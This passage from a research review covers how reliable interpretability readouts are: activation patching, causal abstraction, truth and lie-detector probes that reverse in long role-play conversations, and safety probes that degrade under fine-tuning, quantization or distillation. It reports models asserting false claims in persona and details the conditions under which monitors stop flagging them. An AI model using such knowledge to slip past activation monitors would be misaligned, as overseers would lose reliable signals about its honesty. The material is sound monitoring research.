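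Combining coordinates from two natural activations can produce an unnatural one, even when both come from the same class. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind produces points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

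Patching can produce an activation that no input produces and still lead to a correct conclusion. In the three-unit network, patching only the third unit gives such an activation, (1, 0, 5). It differs from the natural activation (5, 0, 5) only in the first unit, which the output ignores, so it is still correct to conclude that the third unit carries x. No input produces (3, 2, 1) either, but that activation switches on the second unit, which ordinary inputs never use.

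Grant and colleagues give an example with the difference of means, a method that researchers also use for steering. A layer with four units feeds three ReLU units, and a positive sum of these means class A. The ReLU units compute

- r₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- r₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two natural activations. The mean for class A minus the mean for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to either class B activation makes the network output A.

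| Activation | h | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first B activation changes class only because of r₃, which is zero on every natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would take both changes as confirming that the direction controls the class, but the first is weak evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

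An unnatural activation can also have effects that the original test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example by giving later layers another signal from the context. The altered activation still produces A when that signal is weak, but it produces a third class, C, when the signal is stronger, even though a signal of that strength would never produce C by itself. Testing an intervention in several contexts makes this easier to catch, although it's impossible to test every context.

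As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the patching method to keep its altered activations close to an average of natural ones with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the patches' success rate. In small synthetic tests, the learned directions also worked better on new classes. But an activation closer to natural ones can still switch on an unused unit, and they have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

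### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers also use patching to test the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm step by step. This approach, called causal abstraction, requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. The share of cases in which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

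Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map gives perfect agreement, under these conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- every output is reachable from some activation at every layer;
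- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

An example shows why. A network takes two bits, a and b, and outputs a. Its hidden layer is (a, b), and its output is the first unit. Someone might claim that the network first computes p, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and then recovers a by checking whether p differs from b. One can test this claim using a map that turns (a, b) into (p, b).

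When the network runs on (0, 0), the map turns this into p = 0 and b = 0. Replacing p with 1, its value on the input (1, 0), gives p = 1 and b = 0, which map back to (1, 0) in the hidden layer. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100 percent. But the map computes whether the bits differ, and the network never does.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. On the name task, flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network succeeds. In a small network trained on a different task, certain variables had seemed easy to find in early layers and hard to find in the last one when the maps were linear. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps.

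Powerful probes have a similar problem, since they can learn a task themselves instead of finding the answer in the activations. One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model itself learned the task, as one would hope. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps will also miss any concepts that a network stores non-linearly.

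Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. The map that the theorem guarantees may amount to a huge lookup table, which may not be learnable from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low.

Neither restriction solves the earlier problem. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network is linear, and patching along it gives the right output for every pair of numbers, including untested pairs. The problem is visible in the hidden activations, because patching makes the second unit nonzero.

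## How a concept's direction changes within a conversation

Patching artificially puts a network into unusual states, but ordinary text also changes its activations. During a conversation, the weights stay fixed while each message adds to the context from which the model computes its next activations. The opposite-day result mentioned at the start comes from a study by Lampinen and colleagues, who fitted a reader for factuality and tracked its scores through several conversations.

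### A factuality reader and its margin

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, and they filtered the results by hand. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, so a method for reading activations could not succeed by detecting the word. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Others were specific to a conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

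For each question they ran the model once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. The reader therefore scores both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They trained a logistic regression on 90 percent of the generic questions and summarised its performance on other questions with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

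Here φ is the reader's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answers to two questions score 4 and 3 and the non-factual ones score −3 and −1, the margin is (4 − (−3)) + (3 − (−1)) = 11. A negative margin means non-factual answers score higher overall. Because the margin is a sum, one question where the non-factual answer scores much higher can outweigh several where the factual answer still scores higher.

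The opposite-day prompt tells the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer and gives two examples. The instruction alone weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers to held-out questions, and adding the examples reversed it. A reader for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern for both factual and ethical answers.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their reader had learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the factual answer. The two are nearly always the same in ordinary use, because developers train assistants to be truthful. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, where the prompt called for wrong answers but the labels still followed the facts. The refitted reader had to pick out the factual answer under both kinds of prompt, and they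 used it for the longer conversations.

### Consciousness and chakras

One of these conversations, about the model's own consciousness, came from an earlier paper that one of the researchers co-wrote. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

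In both cases the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for on-topic questions became negative. The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where the reader worked at all, starting about a third of the way through the model. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

The reading could change back quickly. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin substantially back towards the factual side, though it stayed below zero.

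Stories had much less effect. When the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, the margin hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed it more, but far less than the conversations did. The stories were new, so familiarity can't explain their smaller effect, even though *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that statements from familiar fiction change models' judgements of truth less than unfamiliar synthetic statements do.

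The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly even without a prior conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring change.

### The answers changed too

Lampinen and colleagues also measured how often Gemma 3 27B answered each set of questions correctly.

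| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The margin and the model's answers both changed on the topic of the conversation, but neither changed much on general facts, so the main result is not an example of malleability. The chakra conversation is the clearer case because the model got every chakra question wrong afterwards, whereas its answers about consciousness became mixed. It is also easier to say which answers about chakras are right.

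After the model had criticised its own chakra answers, the margin for *generic* questions fell, though the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly. This side result is the closest thing to malleability. Lampinen and colleagues did not expect the drop and tentatively suggest that playing the critic makes the model less confident.

The main result is arguably worse for a monitor than malleability would be, because the probe starts to score false answers as factual in exactly the conversations where the model has started to give them.

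### Steering that reverses

The reader's scores come from activity at the answer token, which arises too late to have influenced that answer. To test for a causal effect, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether "Yes" or "No" would be correct. Steering along this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" on the chakra questions when there was no earlier conversation, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect had the same sign before and after the conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

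Fixed weights can produce such a reversal if later layers combine the direction with a second signal. Suppose the preference for "Yes" is r·s, where s is the activity along the steered direction and r is 1 in an ordinary conversation and −1 in the chakra role. Adding 2 to s then raises the preference by 2 in the ordinary conversation and lowers it by 2 in the role. This is one possible mechanism, and Lampinen and colleagues did not establish what actually causes the reversal.

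They also acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts, and that asking a question may change the role the model is playing.

### Did the direction ever mean truth?

Perhaps the direction tracks what the model treats as true, and the conversation changed that. This would explain why general facts were unaffected, but it doesn't fit the two-sided argument well, because a real change of view is unlikely to reverse with every message.

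Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit role-play better. On this account, the direction tracks what the current role would assert, so it shifts sharply when the role changes and moves little when the model only narrates a story. The refitted reader could still be tracking what the role believes, but not simply what it says, because on opposite day the reader's output had to be the opposite of what the role said. Someone playing opposite day knows the right answers and reverses them for fun, but the speaker in the chakra conversation appears to mean what it says. The table shows which properties the factually correct answer has in each setting.

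| Setting | Agrees with the facts | Agrees with the role's beliefs | Is what the role would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| Opposite day | yes | yes | no |
| Chakra conversation | yes | no | no |

Training on the first two settings rules out a reader of the last column, but it can't distinguish the facts from the role's beliefs.

It is also possible that the direction never represented truth and only matched it on the training questions. This overlaps with the role account, because a direction for the role's beliefs could match truth on those questions too. But it suggests that a reader trained on better examples might still find the facts in the same activations. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a reader on the topical questions after a conversation, so their results leave this open.

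### Readers tested on personas

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried better training examples on three models, including Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther, a wizard from Harry Potter or a chemist who believes in phlogiston. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that a reader could not succeed by recognising the prompt. The task was to rank the answer that the ordinary assistant would give above the persona's.

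Many existing readers failed. On Gemma 3 27B, one had an AUC of 0.982 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.201 when both followed the persona prompt. To find out what such readers were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which the true answer lacked some property that usually goes with truth:

- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6.
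- Likelihood: a scoring rule has rewarded wrong answers, so the model expects another one.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.

In Gemma 3 27B, a reader trained on plain true and false statements placed in the model's own turn had an AUC of 0.000 on the Nora test, ranking Nora's belief above the right answer every time. Readers trained on the same statements had AUCs of 0.791 in Llama 3.3 70B and 1.000 in Gemma 4 31B. An ordinary truth reader therefore picks up different things in different models, even when the training examples are identical.

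Their own reader uses one added kind of example. The prompt orders the model always to say "No", the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" still counts as the truthful answer. This raised the AUC on the Nora test to 0.999 in Gemma 3 27B. On the personas, with both answers under the same prompt, the average AUC was 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.976 in Llama, but for the Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3 it was only 0.693.

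For most of these personas, a linear reader can still distinguish the facts from what the persona asserts in Gemma's activations. This favours the view that many truth directions never quite represented truth. However, the new training examples closely resemble opposite day, and Lampinen and colleagues' refitted reader still flipped in the same model. Von Klinski and colleagues also used single questions about the outside world and read the activation at the end of the turn, whereas in the longer conversations the model had apparently already argued for the claims itself, some of which were about its own nature. Running von Klinski and colleagues' reader on the chakra conversation would show which of these differences matters.

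*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a role alone can flip the reading. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play Darwin and 14 other historical characters, and it took on the identity every time. A truth reader then gave slightly higher scores to false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, than to false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. But the scores for the believed claims did not reach the range of true statements. The effect was also small when the prompt gave up to 32 biographical questions and answers instead of naming the character.

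Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the claims in the user's turn, so the model was not asserting them, but they report that scoring the claims in the model's turn made no significant difference. Perhaps the reading of a claim reverses only when the conversation includes arguments for it, and not when it merely establishes a character who would accept it. Neither study tests this directly.

### Contrast-consistent search

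Labels are one way in which the wrong concept gets into a reader, so a method that needs none might seem safer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that treats opposite answers consistently. It takes the activation x⁺ for a statement followed by "Yes" and x⁻ for the same statement followed by "No", and trains a linear probe to assign them probabilities p that minimise the average of

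(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second keeps it from assigning 0.5 to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss does not distinguish truth from falsehood, or from any other property that one answer has and the other lacks, such as being what a flat-earther would say. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) recount a proof by other researchers that arbitrary probes can achieve the same loss as any CCS probe.

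Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 probes that correctly classified at least 90 percent of held-out generic questions when no conversation came before the questions. After the long conversations, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions, where the supervised reader had remained accurate.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check whether a CCS probe contradicts itself on opposing statements, such as a harmful stereotype and its negation. Their contradiction index is

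CI = p(x⁺)·p(x̄⁺) + p(x⁻)·p(x̄⁻)

where the bar marks the opposing statement. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for one statement and 0.14 for the other, and "No" the remainder, the index is 0.20. If it gives "Yes" 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77, because it accepts both. A low index still doesn't show that the probe tracks truth, since a probe that always preferred the stereotype would have one too.

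### Changes in context and in wording

A truth reader should respond to context in some cases. For example, whether "The children are wet" is true of a picture depends on what else you know about the picture. Schouten and colleagues tested how readers respond to context by putting related statements before a claim in two older models, Llama 2 and OLMo. In one test on Llama 2 7B, a logistic reader gave claims on their own an average probability of being true of 0.50. The average was 0.78 after supporting statements and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

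For the same reader, unrelated statements or random characters shifted the probability by about as much as the relevant statements did. Training the reader on examples that included supporting or contradicting statements roughly halved this error.

Schouten and colleagues then moved the activations of a supporting statement in Llama 2 13B towards "false" along the truth direction. The probability of the claim it supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it relates one statement to another, which is evidence against the direction being just an accident of the training examples. But a direction that represents what a speaker accepts could have the same effect.

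Small changes in wording can also make truth harder to read. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged them in the style of Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new readers on each altered version, so a drop in performance could not come from applying an old direction to new text.

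Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but their AUC fell as the text became less probable under the model. Translation also lowered the AUC, even though it did not make the text measurably less probable. Negation did not lower the AUC of the non-linear probes, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes and not from the activations.

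Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to superficial features of the text. But part of the drop may simply be because a typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge the statement. The model's own true-or-false judgements also got worse, and in the test on simple statements they got worse faster than the readers did. As in the chakra conversation, the model's activity and behaviour changed together.

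### SAE features over a long context

The same question arises for SAE features, which researchers usually label from short snippets of text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues point out in *Priors in Time* (2025) that a standard SAE treats each token's activation separately and assumes that the number of active concepts stays about the same throughout a text. They found that activations in two language models vary along more dimensions later in a text. The preceding 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's activation, so neighbouring activations are far from independent.

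A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with too few active latents for the local dimensions of the data provably must sometimes switch latents between nearly identical activations. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent at a time, and its two latents have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.72, 0.70) has dot products of 0.996 and 0.992 with these directions, so the first latent fires. For the nearly identical activation (0.70, 0.72), the dot products swap and only the second latent fires. If activations become more complex as a conversation goes on, a feature could therefore stop firing even though the model still represents the concept.

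Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new, and using a sparse code only for the new part. Their method reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 2B about as well as standard SAEs did. In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's more cleanly than standard SAE features did. A role would depend on slowly changing information like who is speaking, so a method that reads only fast-changing features could miss a change of role.

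These experiments compare whole patterns of features, so they don't show whether any one feature's meaning changes. Lampinen and colleagues argue that, because the factuality direction flipped, researchers shouldn't assume SAE features keep their meaning, but they did not test SAEs. A direct test would label a feature from short texts and check whether the label still predicts when the feature fires late in a long conversation.

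## Whether a reading survives further training

Unlike a conversation, which changes only a network's activations, further training also changes its weights. A probe built before that training may no longer fit the activations afterward. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first, because an animal's brain keeps changing long after the animal has learned a task.

### Drift in the brain

Representational drift is a gradual change in the neural activity that accompanies a familiar stimulus or task, with no obvious change in behaviour. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, studied it in mice that had learned to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue. The recordings covered hundreds of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning and movement. The mice kept performing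 as before, but 60 percent of the neurons strongly tuned to a place in the maze changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80 percent within 30 days.

A linear decoder fitted to one day's activity made larger errors on days further from that one, so some of the drift was in directions the decoder used. But a single decoder fitted to several days at once was only slightly worse than a new decoder for each day, and it did better on the real data than on simulated random drift. On any one day, many decoders work about equally well because the activity is redundant, and fitting to that day's data alone does not favor the ones that will keep working. Letting the decoder's weights change by roughly 12 to 25 percent per session was enough to match the daily decoders.

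*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) found that measured drift does not follow a Gaussian random walk. It also shows that if drift happens through abrupt changes in a few cells at a time, a readout that keeps adjusting can use this to stay more stable.

Some apparent drift may come from changes in the subject's behaviour. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who saw the same pictures in six sessions over several weeks. Their gaze patterns differed more between sessions that were further apart in time. When the researchers dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had not looked at and fed the result to an image network with fixed weights, the network's activity drifted too. Recording only a small part of a brain area can also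 make a stable readout hard to detect, as *Stability through plasticity* shows in simulations. Researchers can avoid both problems in language models by repeating an input exactly and recording every unit.

*The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* found that drift in the visual cortex of mice strongly resembles the drift that dropout causes in artificial networks trained on images.

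### Three ways a frozen probe can fail

A frozen probe is one that a researcher fits to one version of a model and applies unchanged to a later version. Suppose a probe reads the first of two units and flags a request as harmful when that unit is above 0. Further training could change the activations in these ways:

| Change | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Frozen AUC | Harmless requests flagged | Refitted AUC |
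|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| everything shifts by (3, 0) | (5, 1), (5, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| a quarter turn | (−1, 2), (1, 2) | (−1, −2), (1, −2) | 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| the first unit goes to zero | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |

After the shift, the probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, but every request now scores above its threshold of 0. Moving the threshold to 3 fixes this. After the quarter turn, the probe's weights must change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). When the first unit goes to zero, the information is lost, and changing the weights can't recover it.

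A researcher can distinguish the last case from the other two by refitting the probe and testing it on examples held out from its training. Even if a refitted linear probe fails, the concept may still be present in a non-linear form or at another layer.

Shifts in a probe's scores are easy to miss because AUC does not measure them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied frozen probes to models compromised by a small amount of fine-tuning, and corrected the threshold using only benign prompts. In one test the frozen probes had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.942, though a classifier given only the words reached 0.813. Using the probe's own score as a training target can also cause a shift. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), refitted probes could still read the signal after such training.

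### Quantization and adapters

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of frozen probes. It covers two kinds of routine update, quantization and LoRA fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices (an adapter) to add to them. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

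Duan trained logistic probes for four concepts at six layers of two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated this with five samples of the training data. Applying the probes to up to 12 updated versions of each model gave 2,520 combinations of probe and updated model. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantization caused a large drop in about 2 percent of cases, LoRA in 43 percent, whether the developer merged the adapter into the weights or kept it separate, and QLoRA in 54 percent. About one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, but none did after quantization.

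The concept mattered a great deal as well.

| Probe | Median AUC before the update | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| personal information in the text | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| high-stakes situation | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates are averages over all the updates, and a third of the cases were quantizations, which hardly ever did damage. Judging from the totals, fine-tuning alone caused large drops for 82 to 86 percent of the privacy probes and 8 to 12 percent of the refusal probes.

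Part of the gap comes from the cutoff. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of the same width, AUC can be converted into the distance between the two averages. By this measure, a refusal probe has to lose about 35 percent of that distance before its AUC falls by 0.05, while a privacy probe has to lose only 19 percent. The privacy probes were still much more fragile, with a median AUC drop of 0.089, compared with 0.005 for refusal.

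Duan suggests that personal details may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to rewrite text without personal information. But the refusal probes held up well even after fine-tuning on refusals and safety, so training a behaviour does not always spoil the related probe.

In most cases the information survived. In a check of 42 cases, refitted probes regained a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without any labels, by a method called realignment:

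1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model.
2. Fit a map A that takes each new activation x′ as close as possible to the old one.
3. Apply the frozen probe to Ax′ instead of x′.

In the example above, A would be the quarter turn back. Of the 216 cases in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired them all. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. The privacy probes far exceeded it. Their AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the map, the probes got much worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

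### Why a rotated direction can leave a probe working

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested heavier training and found much less damage. Each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger model R1.

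Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successor, but the frozen probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts not used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

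A frozen probe can still separate the classes well after a moderate rotation. If both classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation, or 87 percent at 30 degrees. At that angle, a probe that would have an AUC of 0.95 if refitted has an AUC of 0.92 when frozen.

A concept's direction can rotate without reducing the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes. Suppose the probe reads only the first unit, and the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts differ by (4, 0) in the base model and by (4, 2.3) in its successor. The direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the average scores are still 4 apart because the added difference is on the second unit, which the probe doesn't read. A refitted probe could use that difference to separate the classes better.

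This seems to be part of what happened. On XSTest, the successors' own probes scored higher than the base models' probes in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052, so the frozen probes could miss some of the available separation without scoring worse than before. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98 percent of that separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles, though Tsatsos treats this comparison as exploratory.

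Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. The angle also did not usefully predict how much a probe's AUC would change.

Although the AUCs stayed steady, the probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models. At the default threshold, the probes had flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent. An auditor who looked only at AUC would have reused these probes without noticing the increase.

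### The two studies on the same prompts

Duan reports frequent failures overall and Tsatsos almost none, but their results on XSTest largely agree. Like Tsatsos's probes, Duan's "refusal" probes separate XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones; they do not measure whether the model refuses. Their median change was −0.005, with large drops in 8 percent of cases.

The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. If one transfer in ten failed badly, eight independent transfers would all succeed 43 percent of the time. Tsatsos also chose the layer where a reader worked best on the base model, while Duan counted the results from all six fixed layers.

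The disagreement therefore seems to depend more on the choice of concept than on the type of training. But the comparison covers only one set of prompts, and it doesn't establish how well probes for personal information would survive distillation. Even if a model's refusal probe is stable, its other probes may not be.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own outputs instead of on examples to imitate. GRPO, a common version, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with a public checkpoint trained with GRPO on school mathematics. The concept studied was whether a prompt calls for reasoning or for recall of a fact.

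Refitted probes separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 1.00 in both models. However, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45 across the layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

Nabi did not test the old probe on the new model, so the result does not show that the old probe would fail. If the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.9999 and each class's activations varied equally in every direction, a cosine of 0.45 between the two probes would still give the old one an AUC of about 0.95. The task was also easy, since a classifier using only word counts reached 0.991.

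In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning hardly changed the models' representations. Comparing each model before and after training, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9998 between activations for the same prompt and at least 0.999 between safety directions. The frozen probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to be used to test whether a probe survives change.

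Reinforcement learning can evidently change a model's activations a little or a lot, depending on the training. The two cosines are not directly comparable, because Tsatsos scaled each unit by its standard deviation and Nabi did not. Tsatsos found that without this scaling, a few units with very large activations make the cosine unstable. Nabi also took the trained model from a public release, so other steps in its training may have contributed to the change in activations.

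*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) directly compares frozen and refitted probes. The model is given a text that assigns a task to each of several names, and is then asked for the task of one of them. During GRPO training, the accuracy of a frozen probe for the right task fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe reached 0.792. Refitting thus recovered about half of the loss. That half occurred because the direction moved, and the rest because the task had become harder for any linear probe to read at that place.

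### Drift, realignment and collapse

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives the clearest example of the third kind of failure, in which a refitted probe fails too. The paper examines natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description.

In experiments on small models, the performance of frozen readers fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Fitting a map to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored it in all three cases, and the same method also worked for six pairs of networks trained from different seeds. Rotating the activations recovered about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing them along 16 to 64 directions.

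So this drift involves more than rotation, and a method that allows only rotations would correct only part of it. Leask and Al Moubayed also found that simple transformations explain part of the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models in some cases. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, so that these transformations don't affect the probe.

Representation collapse is a different problem, in which training removes information from the activations. Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to versions rebuilt from descriptions of them, hoping to make the descriptions more accurate. If an activation is (a, b) and its description conveys only a, the rebuilt version is (a, 0), so this training shrinks b towards zero. At every training strength Dingeto tried, newly trained linear probes were less accurate than before, but the model predicted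 text just as well. Unchanged text prediction is therefore not evidence that a concept is still readable. Because the probes were linear, the experiment does not rule out that some information survives in a non-linear form, but shrinking part of an activation does remove information about that part.

Dingeto then tried the reverse, adding linear heads during training that reward the model for keeping chosen facts readable. In a model with 160 million parameters, the facts were whether each of 64 words had occurred recently. Newly trained probes reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. Any increase in prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero.

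The gain did not last when ordinary training continued without the heads. The AUC for one group of words dropped from 0.983 to 0.827 after 250 steps and to 0.789 after 2,000, close to the 0.770 of the model that never had heads. Each measurement used a fresh probe, so realigning an old one would not have helped. Patching the activations barely changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that the information was lost because the model hardly used it and ordinary training therefore did little to preserve it. Applying the heads at every tenth step kept the AUC at about 0.85 to 0.90.

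### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes in representation

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour long before it changes the underlying representation. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which several expressions can stand for the same hidden symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expressions.

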